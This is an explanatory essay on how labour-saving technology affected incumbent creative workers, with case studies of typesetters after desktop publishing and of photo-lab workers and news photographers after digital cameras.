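# Who adapts and who is pushed out when creative work is automated

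## How to tell whether a creative worker adapted or was pushed out

Labour-saving technology has changed creative occupations many times. Recorded sound replaced the orchestras that accompanied silent films, drum machines and samplers replaced session players, and digital cameras eliminated most film processing. In the 1980s, desktop publishing software took over much of typesetting. Since 2022, generative AI systems have produced, from written requests, the kinds of images and text that illustrators, copywriters and translators used to sell. Economists have written a great deal about how such technology affects the number of people in an occupation and their pay, but it is harder to determine what happened to the people who already worked there when it arrived.

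Incumbents are people who were already in the occupation when the tool arrived, and newcomers are people who entered it afterward. A trade can flourish because of newcomers while its incumbents lose their livelihoods, and most published statistics mix the two groups.

### Four outcomes for an incumbent

Incumbents move up when they shift to work that pays more or gives them more say over the product, as when a photo retoucher becomes an art director. They move sideways when they shift to different work on about the same terms. They are squeezed when they stay in the occupation but have less work, lower pay or less skilled tasks. They exit when they leave the occupation for another one, unemployment or retirement.

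Exit overlaps with moving up and moving sideways. A typesetter who takes a better-paid job as a designer, for example, has left typesetting and also moved up. We therefore can't conclude much from an exit without knowing what job the worker took next and what it paid. The category also depends on when we observe the worker. A freelancer who loses half of her clients this year counts as squeezed, but if she gives up freelancing three years later, she counts as an exit, even though both are part of the same decline.

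Saying that a worker was "pushed out" is also a claim about cause. A compositor who retires at 65, as he had always planned, has left the trade, but automation didn't push him out. To attribute a worker's exit to a new tool, one has to know roughly what would have happened without it, and that requirement causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

### What job counts leave open

Suppose the publishers in a city employ 100 typesetters and 50 designers when a page-layout program arrives, and 30 typesetters and 130 designers fifteen years later. (These numbers are invented. What happened to real typesetters is documented.) Assume for simplicity that the original 50 designers all stayed and that nobody new took up typesetting. The counts still don't show whether the other 70 typesetters became designers, because they fit both of the following cases.

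| | Every departing typesetter became a designer | No departing typesetter became a designer |
|---|---|---|
| Typesetters at the end | 30 | 30 |
| Designers at the end | 130 | 130 |
| Designers who used to set type | 70 | 0 |
| Designers from outside both trades | 10 | 80 |
| Typesetters who went elsewhere, retired or lost work | 0 | 70 |

Any number of converts from 0 to 70 fits the counts equally well. Total employment doesn't narrow the range, because it rises from 150 to 160 in every case. No one can tell from these counts alone whether the trade adapted.

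Even if no workers switch to the new kind of work, an occupation can shrink without dismissals when employers don't fill the jobs left by retirements and other ordinary departures. If 8 percent of typesetters leave in a normal year and nobody takes their places, 100 typesetters become 29 after fifteen years. A planned retirement and a layoff at 45 each lower the count by one, so the count alone can't show which happened.

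### When cheaper work means more work

Counts do show how much work of a given kind is left. That amount depends on the demand response, meaning how much more of a product buyers want when its price falls. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity, written e here, which is roughly the percentage rise in purchases when the price drops by 1 percent.

Suppose a tool halves both the labour and the price of each piece. If the elasticity of demand, e, is constant, the lower price multiplies sales by 2^e, so employment is multiplied by 2^e × ½, or 2^(e−1).

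The same tool, saving the same labour, can shrink one trade and enlarge another. With e = 0.5, the multiplier is 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, so 100 jobs become 71. With e = 1.5, it is 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so 100 jobs become 141. At e = 1, the number of jobs stays the same because the extra sales exactly use up the labour saved.

The formula holds only if buyers get the whole saving. If the firm keeps part of it and the price falls by only a quarter, sales rise by 54 percent even with e = 1.5, and 100 jobs become 77. The formula also doesn't determine who gets the new jobs.

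Cloth is the textbook case of a strong demand response. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, notes that nineteenth-century machines removed 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. If hours per worker were unchanged, output must have grown more than fiftyfold. Few creative products seem likely to have that much unmet demand, but intuition about elasticity is often poor, so it needs to be measured in each market.

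### Automating a task and automating an occupation

Bessen argues that people confuse automating a task with automating an occupation. A machine automates a task when it performs the task or reduces the human time it takes, but it automates an occupation only when it takes over all of the occupation's tasks. Complete automation causes a net loss of jobs in the occupation, while partial automation may or may not, depending on demand.

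Historically, almost all automation has been partial. Bessen traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census forward to 2010 and found that automation largely explained the disappearance of only one, elevator operator. Boardinghouse keepers declined because people stopped wanting boardinghouses, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete. Telegraph operators were still no better placed than elevator operators, since their occupation disappeared too. The finding covers only past machines, and Bessen allowed that future AI might automate whole jobs.

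Partial automation can cut jobs even where demand is healthy, if it lets one occupation take over another's work. Before desktop publishing, a designer drew a page and sent it to typesetters, who pasted it up. The designer then marked corrections and sent it back for another round. Once designers could make the changes on a screen, it made economic sense for them to compose the finished page too, and in Bessen's account they replaced the typesetters.

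Bessen examined 317 US occupations between 1980 and 2013, using the share of workers with a computer on the job as a proxy for automation. Allowing for offshoring, employment in an occupation with average computer use grew about 1.7 percent a year faster than in one without computers. But this growth came partly at the expense of other occupations, since an occupation grew more slowly the more others in its industry used computers. After Bessen subtracted this effect, the gain was 0.45 percent a year, and the lowest-paid quarter of occupations had a loss of 0.43 percent a year.

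These are associations, but Bessen checked the order of events and found that computer use in one decade predicted employment growth in the next, while growth did not predict later computer use. This makes it less likely that fast-growing occupations simply bought more computers, but a third factor could still have caused both.

Bessen's model also gives a plausible account of how individual workers are squeezed. Suppose a new tool raises output, but only for people who complete costly training. The most skilled workers gain most from the training, so they take it, and competition among them drives down the price of the service. At the new price, a less skilled worker would no longer earn enough to justify the training. A newcomer of that ability would stay out of the trade, but an incumbent who has spent years on the old method will carry on with it at a lower rate for as long as it still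 beats the best job available elsewhere. On this view, whether a worker is squeezed or leaves depends heavily on what other work they could do.

The data fit that story reasonably well. Pay gaps within occupations widened more where computer use was higher. The effect was large enough to account for about 45 percent of the growth since 1990 in the gap between the median US wage and the 90th percentile. However, Bessen did not track individual workers who ended up on the lower-paid side of those gaps.

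### Whether the machine takes the easy part or the hard part

Two illustrators who each lose a third of their tasks to software might fare quite differently if one loses the tedious tasks and the other loses the ones clients were paying for. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) builds a model around this difference and tests it on four decades of US data.

The model has two main assumptions. The first is that a worker can do any task at or below her own level of expertise and none above it. The second, called bundling, is that everyone in an occupation has to do all of its tasks that machines have not taken over. An expert task, one that only trained or experienced people in the occupation can do well, therefore keeps wages up by keeping other people out.

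If a machine takes over the inexpert tasks in a job, workers spend more of the day on the hard ones. They produce more of value and fewer people qualify for the remaining work, so wages rise and employment falls. In the formal model, the fall is only relative, because employment in the occupation holds level while newly opened occupations grow. If a machine takes over the expert tasks, people who could not have done the job before now can, so employment rises and wages fall.

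Computers took routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, with different results. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their numbers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost the calculating and checking and kept the counting and stocking. Over the same period, their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

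Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 across 303 occupations. They used a language model's numerical representations of sentences to match tasks that had only been reworded, so that they could list which tasks were removed, retained and added. They scored each task's expertise by how rare and specialised its vocabulary is. This measure is crude, and executives' work scores low because its descriptions are vague, but the results are sensible for some creative and publishing jobs. Proofreaders no longer had to place proof and copy side by side on a reading board, a task that scores very low, so the average expertise score of their tasks rose. Photographers gained the task of manipulating digital images with specialised software, which scores high.

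A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in an occupation's expertise went with wages a little under 2 percent higher and, holding the number of tasks constant, about 5 percent fewer jobs over a decade. A rise of a full standard deviation went with wages about 18 percent higher, but that would be a very large change for one decade, since the average across the US workforce was under a hundredth of a standard deviation. The wage effect is statistically solid, but it accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in wage changes that remains after the other factors in the regression, so expertise is only one of many influences on what happens to an occupation.

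The number of tasks in an occupation matters separately from the average expertise they require. Occupations whose number of tasks grew by 10 percent had about 3 percent higher wages and 14 percent higher employment. Losing tasks had the opposite effect, so an occupation can lose its dull tasks, gain in average expertise, and still suffer from having fewer tasks.

The evidence for the theory's employment predictions is shakier than the evidence for its wage predictions. When Autor and Thompson isolated the changes due to routine work, which computers could most easily take over, the predicted fall in employment appeared clearly only after they dropped four occupations where employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. The model assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks no machine can do, and these four came close to violating that assumption.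 The theory may have the same problem with an occupation that AI might take over almost entirely.

It also assumes elastic demand, e greater than 1 in the notation above. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping and did not want more when it became cheaper. That explanation is a serious alternative for creative work, where demand is often in dispute.

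The model's largest omission for this question is the individual worker. In the model, nobody retrains, nobody is unemployed, and changing occupation takes no time. The data also leave out individuals, because they contain only the average wage in each occupation, which can change without anyone's pay changing. If five clerks earn $20 an hour and five earn $30, the average is $25. If the five lower-paid clerks leave, the average rises to $30 without anyone getting a raise. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in the pay of workers who stayed from changes in who worked in the occupation. Their results suggested that both affected average wages, but the estimates were too imprecise to separate the two effects with confidence.

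A growing occupation may be bad news for the people already in it. The near-tripling of inventory clerks created openings for newcomers but very possibly put pressure on existing clerks. Power looms created many weaving jobs, yet factories quickly wiped out the handloom weavers after 1815, according to economic historians cited by Autor and Thompson in *Beyond Job Displacement*. Autor and Thompson argue that new kinds of expertise usually benefit different people from those whose expertise has just lost its value. That is probably right, but they support it with examples, such as factory workers who rarely became programmers, and establishing it would require tracking the workers themselves.

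### Comparing the change with a change elsewhere

Suppose retouchers average ten commissions a month before a new tool appears and seven after. Some of that drop may come from a weak economy. If sound editors, whose work the tool doesn't affect, went from ten to nine over the same months, a reasonable estimate of the tool's effect is three minus one, or two lost commissions a month. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

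The assumption can be wrong without anyone noticing. Iscenko and Millet (2026), whose study appears in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, found that US job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI. But the decline began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and they argue that its timing fits rising interest rates better. A comparison that began in late 2022 could easily mistake the effect of interest rates for the effect of ChatGPT. Researchers usually guard against this by checking that the two groups followed similar trends for some time before the tool arrived.

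The tool can also affect the comparison group indirectly. Designers would be unsuitable as a comparison for typesetters, because the software moved work from typesetters to designers, and the gap between the two groups would count that shift twice and overstate the typesetters' losses. If displaced workers instead crowd into the comparison occupation and lower its pay, the losses will look smaller than they are.

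Researchers studying AI often pick the affected group by exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could technically do or speed up. In 2026 OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* called exposure alone "too blunt" to identify where AI may affect jobs first, and added measures of demand elasticity and of how much the work needs a human. This sensible correction helps forecasts account for how demand responds, but a score for an occupation still can't show which of its workers will cope.

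### Which evidence deserves most weight

Evidence on creative workers comes in several grades. For the question of what happened to incumbents, a reasonable order is this.

1. Records that follow the same workers over time, such as tax files or population registers. These can distinguish all four outcomes, because they show a person's pay before the tool arrived and her job and pay years later. A Swedish register study of shrinking occupations is of this kind. Registers are weaker on unrecorded freelance income, and they contain almost nothing about how much say a person has over the product.

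2. Platform records, from websites where freelancers find clients or sell images. They give exact dates, prices and numbers of jobs, which makes them well suited to difference-in-differences. Their weakness is that a freelancer who vanishes from the site may have found a salaried post, gone to a rival site or given up. They are good evidence of a squeeze and poor evidence of where people went.

3. Occupation counts from censuses, large surveys or payrolls. They cover far more of the workforce than any one platform, often over decades. But they leave the two worlds of typesetters and designers indistinguishable, and attrition looks the same in them as dismissal.

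4. Surveys that ask workers what AI or some earlier tool did to their income. Respondents can report things no register holds, including why they left. They can also be wrong about causes, and people with a grievance may be keener to answer. A professional association that polls its members will miss most of those who have already quit the trade.

5. Interviews and memoirs. These are often the only source on how a change felt and in what order things happened: who got the first training course, which tasks went first, when a client stopped calling. They cannot establish how common any of it was.

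This order applies to only one question, and a good source can outrank a poor one placed above it. A careful survey with a random sample and a good response rate is better evidence than a register whose occupation codes group typesetters with press operators. An interview may be the best evidence available on a different question, whether a worker gained or lost control over the product.

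## Typesetters and page assemblers after desktop publishing

The invented city of 100 typesetters and 50 designers resembles the United States from the 1960s to the 1990s, when new machines took over most of the work of setting type and assembling pages while the number of graphic designers rose. Typesetters could have become designers, but these two trends alone don't show that they did. Newspapers, unions and printing firms left enough records to check this for some groups of workers, though not for the whole trade.

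### How printers made a page

In the 1950s a page began as a sketch showing where the headlines, columns and pictures should go. An operator then typed the text on a Linotype machine. Each keystroke released a small brass mould, and when a line was full, the machine filled the moulds with molten lead to cast the line as a single metal strip. Compositors fitted the strips, headlines and engravings into a steel frame and wedged them tight.

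Arranging metal type took skill, especially in advertisements. A composing-room superintendent at the Los Angeles Times told Fleischman (*The L.A. Times*, 1977) that setting a few words at a slant could take half an hour because he had to saw lead into wedges to hold the line at the right angle.

Photocomposition replaced metal type with type exposed on photographic paper or film. Workers trimmed the paper, waxed the back and stuck it to a board, a job called paste-up. A camera operator then photographed the board to make the printing plate. *Good Night, Gutenberg* (Fleischman, 1978) describes a Los Angeles compositor who visited a small newspaper in Idaho and watched a woman paste up a large advertisement in minutes. The same work would have taken a trained printer an hour or more in metal.

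Colour catalogues and magazines needed another craft, film stripping. Strippers sat at a light table and layered film negatives of text and pictures, cutting masks and lining up the film so that each ink landed in the right place. They also had to know when to let one colour slightly overlap its neighbour to prevent white gaps on the printed sheet.

Desktop publishing emerged in 1985 from a combination of several products. Aldus's PageMaker let users arrange pages on a Macintosh screen, and Adobe's PostScript, a language for describing pages, let them print the same file on a cheap laser printer or a high-resolution typesetting machine. According to a history of the trade in WhatTheyThink, a printing-industry publication, designers were soon proofing pages in their own offices and sending disks out for final output, bypassing the typesetting services without quite realizing it.

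| New method | Step it removed | Who did the remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| Punched tape that drove the casting machine, from the 1950s | Typing each line at a Linotype | Typists, sometimes at a news agency |
| Photocomposition, 1960s and 1970s | Casting lead and fitting it into a frame | Typists and paste-up workers |
| Newsroom terminals, from the 1970s | Retyping what a reporter had already typed | Reporters and editors |
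| PageMaker and PostScript, from 1985 | Ordering type from a typesetter and pasting it down | Designers |
| Electronic prepress, mainly 1990s | Layering film negatives by hand | Computer operators at printing firms and at their customers |

Printers who retrained for a new task could find that it was soon automated too. Herb Mann, a foreman at the Los Angeles Times, once advised students in a Linotype course to switch to paste-up. By 1977 he could see that computers would do paste-up as well. When Fleischman asked what he would tell a beginner, Mann said he didn't know.

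Bessen's example of designers replacing typesetters covers the years after 1985. By then, the Washington Post and the New York Daily News had already lost about half of their printers to photocomposition.

### The New York job guarantee

New York's newspaper printers had unusual power over new machines. Their union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, even included the composing-room foremen. Parker (2022), in *Adapt or Resist?*, traces how the local used that power from 1948 to 1974. It first claimed the work on any new machine for its own members, then insisted on rules that made the machine uneconomical. Under a 1961 agreement, for example, a newspaper that wanted to use punched tape had to train twice as many operators as it needed, in a 70-week course at full union wages. In 1965 the union won a veto over automated equipment.

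Some printers lost their jobs because their union resisted automation. Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012) attributes the closure of four of the city's seven newspapers partly to the union's 114-day strike of 1962–63. The Long Island Star-Journal had argued that it could not survive without automating, and it closed permanently in 1968 after the union struck. Some printers from these papers may have found work at the surviving ones, but the later guarantee covered only people whose employers had survived.

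The printers' union lost its leverage in the spring of 1974. When printers at the Daily News slowed their work, managers published the paper without them, using photocomposition machines and staff from outside the union. Members of the other newspaper unions crossed the picket line, and some did the printers' work.

The printers settled that summer with an eleven-year contract that gave the Times and the Daily News an unlimited right to automate. In return, the publishers promised lifetime jobs to 1,785 regular printers and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times (Dunlap, 2016, *The Last Hot-Type Printer Puts Down His Tools*).

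According to the labour historian Joshua Freeman's *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (2000), the publishers also gained the freedom to ignore seniority when assigning and retraining people, drop old work rules, and shrink the workforce through attrition. The publishers gave each printer a six-month paid leave and offered retirement bonuses, which Freeman puts at $2,500 and Parker at up to $15,000.

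Time's *New York Goes Modern* reported that members approved the deal by 1,009 votes to 41. They had at first voted down every earlier contract that allowed even a little automation. Parker infers that they had been fighting unemployment all along, and accepted the machines once their own jobs were safe. That is plausible, but the printers had also just seen the Daily News publish without them, so they had less to gain from rejecting the deal.

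*Cold Type* (Hochwald, 1988), an anthropologist's study of the city's newspapers, is one source for what happened next at the Times. Hochwald visited the composing room in July 1978, the month the paper gave up metal type. The printers had all taken an eight-week course on the new equipment, taught by people they scornfully called typists. The printers still proofread and pasted up pages by hand, but there were already too many of them for the work, and they knew that computers would soon arrange whole pages. The paper had hired no new printers since 1974.

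Helen Zalph, a printer at the Daily News, gave a similar account in a 1981 interview that appears in History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*. Half the printers had gone, and those who remained produced almost double the work. The guarantee in their contract kept them employed, and Zalph called it "kind of a miracle". But she also said that the computer had destroyed the pride of the craft, because a printer no longer had to know typefaces or type sizes.

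Rudolph Stocker began his apprenticeship at the Times in 1965 and learned the Linotype. He ended up producing advertisements on a Macintosh with InDesign and Photoshop, and left in May 2016 as the last printer with a lifetime job guarantee. In 1969 most of his roughly 800 colleagues had been ahead of him in seniority, so he was likely to be among the last to go. Dunlap does not say in his article how many of the other 809 guaranteed printers at the Times retired, took a bonus or found other work.

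Freeman considers the outcome a "magnificent accomplishment" of trade unionism, because a generation of printers had secure work until the end of their careers while their occupation nearly disappeared. That judgement seems fair for printers already working at the papers that survived. But protecting them meant that the union could not bring in younger printers, and the local shrank. Those young people may not have lost much, since an apprentice who started in 1975 would have spent six years learning a trade that would not last much longer.

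### Printers at other newspapers

The Washington Post signed its own guarantee in 1974 and then repeatedly paid printers to leave. *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003), from the magazine of the American Postal Workers Union (APWU), gives approximate numbers. The Post had about 1,000 printers in 1974 and about 800 after the first buyout. It made further offers every two or three years. When the last Linotype page went to press in October 1980, about 500 printers were left, all retrained to cut and paste paper. The last printers accepted severance soon after a later contract expired in 2000, and a few people once covered by the printers' contract stayed on in jobs under another union.

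A workforce that halves in six years loses about 11 percent of its members a year. Some of the Post's printers would have retired in those years anyway, and the buyouts make it hard to tell who left willingly. A 62-year-old printer may have been glad of the money, while a 45-year-old may have taken it because he expected the next offer to be worse.

The Los Angeles Times had no printers' union, but it too promised that no permanent employee would lose a job to automation. It could keep that promise because it had almost stopped hiring full-time composing-room staff in the early 1960s. When it gave up metal type in 1974, it moved the remaining Linotype operators, who had at least 22 years' service, to proofreading. But it let go many part-time operators, including some who had worked there for eight years. It also hired typists, most of them women, as temporary staff who knew that layoffs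 would follow.

A few printers at the paper kept real influence over the product. Mann spent his last years before retirement writing typesetting rules for a new editing system, because the editors who would now set type with it couldn't be expected to know the craft. Some workers who had built advertisements in metal moved to a screen-based layout terminal. A systems analyst who had helped design it told Fleischman that they could do things with it that he couldn't.

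Printers with job guarantees could also lose their skilled work. In the 1990s the Chicago Sun-Times had 96 printers with near-lifetime guarantees, but from January 1997 the contract allowed the company to transfer them to other work at the same wage. It moved at least 15 printers, aged 50 to 74, into door-to-door sales, and another 15 took a buyout of $53,104. Only five went to platemaking and engraving. The company filled its other skilled openings with younger people, most of them in their twenties.

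The printers' own union, CWA, gives this account in *Chicago Sun-Times Printers Win Age Bias Ruling*. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found reasonable cause to believe that the company had discriminated by age and had meant the sales jobs to make people quit, though this was not a court judgment. The 15 printers moved into sales would have appeared unaffected in salary records because their wages had not changed.

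Other printers moved to jobs that still used their old skills. A former typesetter recalls in Solidarity's *Recalling the ITU* that some Linotype operators at the Chicago Tribune moved to page make-up or the press room, while others went to small commercial shops that still printed from metal. Bessen's model predicts roughly this for incumbents who don't retrain, but such work was declining. Fleischman found that layoffs, retirements and attrition reduced the staff of Los Angeles Type Founders, which supplied metal type to such commercial shops, from 32 in the mid-1960s to 10 in 1978.

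### When typing replaced typesetting

The loss of skill that Zalph described was happening across the industry. Wallace and Kalleberg (1982), in *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft*, analysed US printing from 1931 to 1978 and concluded that craft workers' skill levels had fallen, largely because employers had shifted to more capital-intensive methods. They argue that shrinking profit margins after the Second World War drove large firms to buy computerized typesetting. Since their data end seven years before PageMaker, desktop publishing can't explain the decline they found.

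Women did much of the simplified work. The typists in Los Angeles were one example, and The Age in Melbourne also hired many women in the 1980s, especially to handle classified advertisements. The historian Jesse Adams Stein, quoted by the Old Treasury Building museum in Melbourne, describes a skilled male craft that became undervalued clerical work before it disappeared in the mid to late 1980s. In New York, Hochwald found that the new technology had created some technical and professional jobs for both men and women, but that most of the new jobs were clerical and offered no advancement.

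Machines had taken over the expert part of typesetting, which in Autor and Thompson's model should raise employment and lower wages. Typesetting did open up to newcomers, but reporters, editors and designers soon did the typing themselves. Unlike the occupations in the model, typesetting kept almost no work of its own, so the typists who had benefited from the earlier machines were vulnerable to further automation.

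### Six printing firms in 1995

Film strippers kept their craft about a decade longer than typesetters did. In the spring of 1995, as the craft was ending, Lewis interviewed 48 people for a study of six printing firms in a midwestern state, *Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs In the Printing Industry* (1997). All six firms were moving from light tables to computers, but they differed in which workers they moved to the new work.

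| Firm | Employees | Union | Who got the computer work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (catalogues) | 700 | Yes | Existing strippers, in order of seniority |
| B | 105 | Yes | Outside hires and a few existing strippers; the firm fired many others |
| C (colour film) | 80 | No | Largely young, college-educated workers, with some former strippers |
| D | 125 | No | Veteran strippers, a few at a time |
| E (advertising card packs) | 238 | No | Ten existing workers, picked for computer literacy |
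| F | 385 | No | Selected strippers, in phases |

At Company A, a manager gave a moral reason for retraining everyone in turn. He didn't want to end up with 55-year-old film strippers and no work for them. The supervisor of the new department had doubts, because people close to retirement would learn at their own pace and he would rather have chosen the trainees himself. But he also thought it was easier to teach a printer to use computers than to teach a computer user the printing trade.

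One of his converts, whom Lewis calls Samson, described six months of headaches, sleeplessness and dreams about work, and nearly gave up. He missed the control he'd had when he worked by hand with film and a knife. Another convert, Pete, enjoyed having new problems to solve every day.

Company B was also unionized, but its strippers fared much worse. The production manager wanted to hire quick, younger people from outside who were comfortable with computers, and kept a couple of highly paid strippers beside them for their knowledge of printing. Dave, who still worked at the light table, now spent much of his time fixing pages that had come out of the computer wrong. He was taking classes in QuarkXPress, a page-layout program, but expected to start again at the bottom. A shop steward explained that the union had once run its own printing schools but could no longer keep up with the software.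 As a result, the union had lost much of its influence over who learned the new work.

At Company C, which opened in 1990, Lewis found young people working at rows of screens. Many were college-educated and had been hired after internships. Jake, a former stripping supervisor, had moved to a computer after three weeks' training. He no longer supervised anyone and missed seeing samples of the printed jobs, but he called the move "the best thing I have ever done", partly because his new colleagues kept asking him about printing. Tom had refused to make the same move and was left with quick, easy corrections.

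The chief executive of Company D felt he'd had no choice about the new technology. The firm hired a consultant to train two veterans for two days a week over six months. One of them, Len, who had been there for 25 years, bought his own computer and studied the manual at home for hours because he thought the company might give up on retraining strippers if he failed. Productivity in the eleven-person prepress department doubled when only four of them worked electronically. That was good news for Len, but it threatened the other seven unless the firm's customers wanted twice as much work.

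Company E chose ten people for their computer skills rather than their seniority and sent them to a course at a technical college. They felt lucky but hurried, and they sensed resentment from those left behind. One of them, aged 50, remembered coming to work with a lump in his throat for a couple of months before he found he could manage. Dana, who wasn't chosen, said film stripping had been like a puzzle and computers were taking the fun out of it.

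Company F gave its trainees the most time to learn. They could book up to half their hours as training, and managers accepted that a two-hour job might take a learner eight. One worker who had moved from stripping to the computer said that stripping had become monotonous and that the computer was far more challenging. He also said that the firm used to need strippers with 15 or 20 years' experience, but now "anyone" could lay down film. His work had become more interesting as his old expertise became less scarce, and a survey reporting that workers like a new tool could miss that second change.

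Lewis concludes that the change produced winners and losers, and that whether a converted stripper had lost skill depended a good deal on the worker's own view. The interviews support this and also suggest that an existing worker's prospects depended heavily on the employer. Samson would probably have fared worse at Company B, whatever his talent. But Company A was also a large firm within a bigger group, and two firms are too few to separate the effect of its retraining policy from that of its size.

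The larger problem is that Lewis mostly heard from people who still had jobs. The study leaves out the strippers whom Company B fired. It also gives no figures for pay before and after conversion, so we can't say whether Pete or Jake moved up or only sideways.

*From Gutenberg to Gates*, a thesis on Edinburgh's printers, found similarly mixed results. The workers had kept part of their skill but now dealt closely with customers, who allowed them much less time for each job. Some could no longer meet their own standards of quality.

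### Did typesetters become designers?

The typesetting trade collapsed. A history in WhatTheyThink estimates that North America had about 4,000 typesetting services at the peak and a few by 1995. Membership of the International Typographical Union fell from around 120,000 in the late 1960s to about 45,000 in 1986, according to APWU.

Employment in prepress trade shops, the independent firms that set type, separated colours or made plates, fell from 70,000 in 1987 to 25,000 about twenty years later. Over the same period, employment in graphic design firms rose from 52,000 to 73,000, and the number of freelance designers rose from about 4,000 to 90,000. Columnist Joe Webb compiled these figures from government statistics for WhatTheyThink.

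On these figures, design gained 107,000 workers and prepress shops lost 45,000. Even if all 45,000 had become designers, 62,000 of the additional designers would have come from elsewhere. This comparison is rough because newspapers and printing firms also employed typesetters, so more workers were displaced than the prepress shops lost. The figures also include everyone on a firm's payroll, such as bookkeepers.

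The growth in design is uncertain as well. Graphic design had no industry code in 1987, and many graphic designers called themselves illustrators, so part of the increase may be existing work under a new label. Freelancers made up four-fifths of the increase, and it is hard to tell from a count of freelancers how much work each had.

Webb also finds it curious that printing lost 230,000 jobs while publishing, design and advertising gained about 250,000. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the printing jobs disappeared in the ten years after 1998, while the gains built up over the twenty years after 1987. Employment in commercial printing was also growing for the first half of those twenty years.

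Bessen confirms from US occupational data that typesetters became fewer while graphic designers became more numerous, as did desktop publishers, an occupation that official forecasters once expected to grow rapidly. Bessen does not say who the new designers were, and there are only hints about this. Counts by occupation, broken down by age, education and sex, would be better evidence.

Bessen found that the share of workers with four or more years of college rose more in occupations that used computers more, even where the job didn't require a degree. If design followed this pattern, a typesetter who had trained as an apprentice would have been competing with a growing number of graduates. Companies B and C and the Sun-Times favoured younger people for new or skilled work, but those jobs were in prepress and production rather than design. The evidence of women entering the trade concerns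 typing and paste-up, so it doesn't show that they entered design as well.

Typesetters also may not have been the first choice for desktop publishing jobs because much of the work moved to places where they didn't work. An industry study that Lewis cites observed that customers were taking back design tasks they had once given to printing firms. An advertising agency that bought a Macintosh already had a designer to use it, and had no particular reason to hire the person who used to set its type.

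A typesetter's best qualification was an eye for type, which lost much of its value when designers began setting type themselves. The WhatTheyThink history notes, with some irritation, that designers who used to cover typesetters' proofs with changes suddenly accepted lower standards in their own work. Later versions of the software restored some of the lost quality.

Of the printers whose later work we know, Stocker made advertisements, Mann wrote typesetting rules, and Len and Jake assembled pages on a screen. All four used their knowledge of printing in computer work, and that should count as adaptation. But none of the accounts describes them taking over the designer's job of deciding how a page should look. Some typesetters no doubt became designers, perhaps more often in small shops, where one person might do everything, but there is very little evidence that typesetters generally did.

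None of these sources follows a whole group of printers into their next jobs. Settling the question would require tracing the later occupations and earnings of people such as the strippers Company B fired or the roughly 500 printers who left the Washington Post between 1974 and 1980.

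## Photographers and photo-lab workers after the digital camera

A photographer who worked on film had to judge the exposure without seeing the result, and usually relied on a laboratory to develop the film and print the negatives. A digital camera shows the picture immediately and produces a file that the photographer can correct on a computer and send to a client in minutes. By 2006 digital cameras were standard among professionals and spreading quickly among amateurs.

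Lab workers fared worst. Photographers took over some of the labs' work, much as designers had taken over typesetting, but they also lost some protection from competition because amateurs could now take usable pictures without years of practice. How much this hurt photographers depended on what they sold, and it varied widely between newspaper staff, stock photographers (who license existing pictures instead of shooting to order) and freelancers who shoot weddings, portraits and advertising.

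### Lab workers

In 2002, film technicians mixed chemicals and ran film through a machine that developed, fixed and washed it. Printer operators then examined the negatives, set the controls, checked the prints for defects and put them in envelopes for customers. More skilled workers retouched negatives, restored faded photographs with an airbrush or coloured portraits by hand. A print machine operator might need only a few hours of training, while an airbrush artist needed several months, according to *Photographic Process Workers and Processing Machine Operators*, a careers guide from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

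Customers took over much of the photo labs' work. By 2006 software did most of the processing of digital images, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics noted that people could print their own pictures at home, use a self-service machine or order online. Photographers took over retouching, and by 2010 most of them did their own editing, according to the bureau's *Photographers*. The labs kept the customers who still used film and those who wanted someone else to make their prints.

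In its 2002 survey of employers, *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, the bureau counted 52,290 machine operators and 27,360 retouchers and other process workers. The surveys from May 2011, May 2020 and May 2023 combine the two groups.

| Year | Lab workers on payrolls | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 79,650 | $9.05 (operators), $9.72 (process workers) |
| 2011 | 50,570 | $10.99 |
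| 2020 | 8,880 | $16.69 |
| 2023 | 5,770 | $17.12 |

Employment fell by 93 percent in about two decades. It fell fastest between 2011 and 2020, by an average of 18 percent a year.

Median pay rose slightly faster than consumer prices, which rose roughly 70 percent between 2002 and 2023, but I doubt that many lab workers got a real raise.

In 2002 drugstores and similar shops employed 6,370 machine operators at an average of $7.48 an hour, while the film and video industry employed 1,640 at $18.20. As shops closed their photo counters, the low-paid jobs disappeared first, and that alone would have raised the occupation's median wage.

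The totals also don't measure how many people lost their jobs. About 70 percent of machine operators worked in retail in 2006, mostly in general merchandise stores and drugstores. A drugstore that closed its photo counter could move the operator to a till, and staff turnover in shops is usually high, so attrition could account for much of the decline. Airbrush artists had more to lose because few other employers wanted their hand skills. Those skills were part of the reason the best-paid tenth of process workers earned more than $17.43 an hour in 2002. Retouching on a computer was the obvious next job, but photographers were learning to do that themselves.

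### Staff news photographers

Digital cameras saved news photographers the trip to the darkroom and let them send pictures from the scene. They also made it easier for reporters, freelancers and passers-by to supply pictures. When CNN laid off several photographers in 2011, it cited the effect of social media and pictures from the public. A staff photographer could still offer skill, local knowledge and the ability to reach a story at short notice, but a newspaper could value these and still not want to pay a salary for them.

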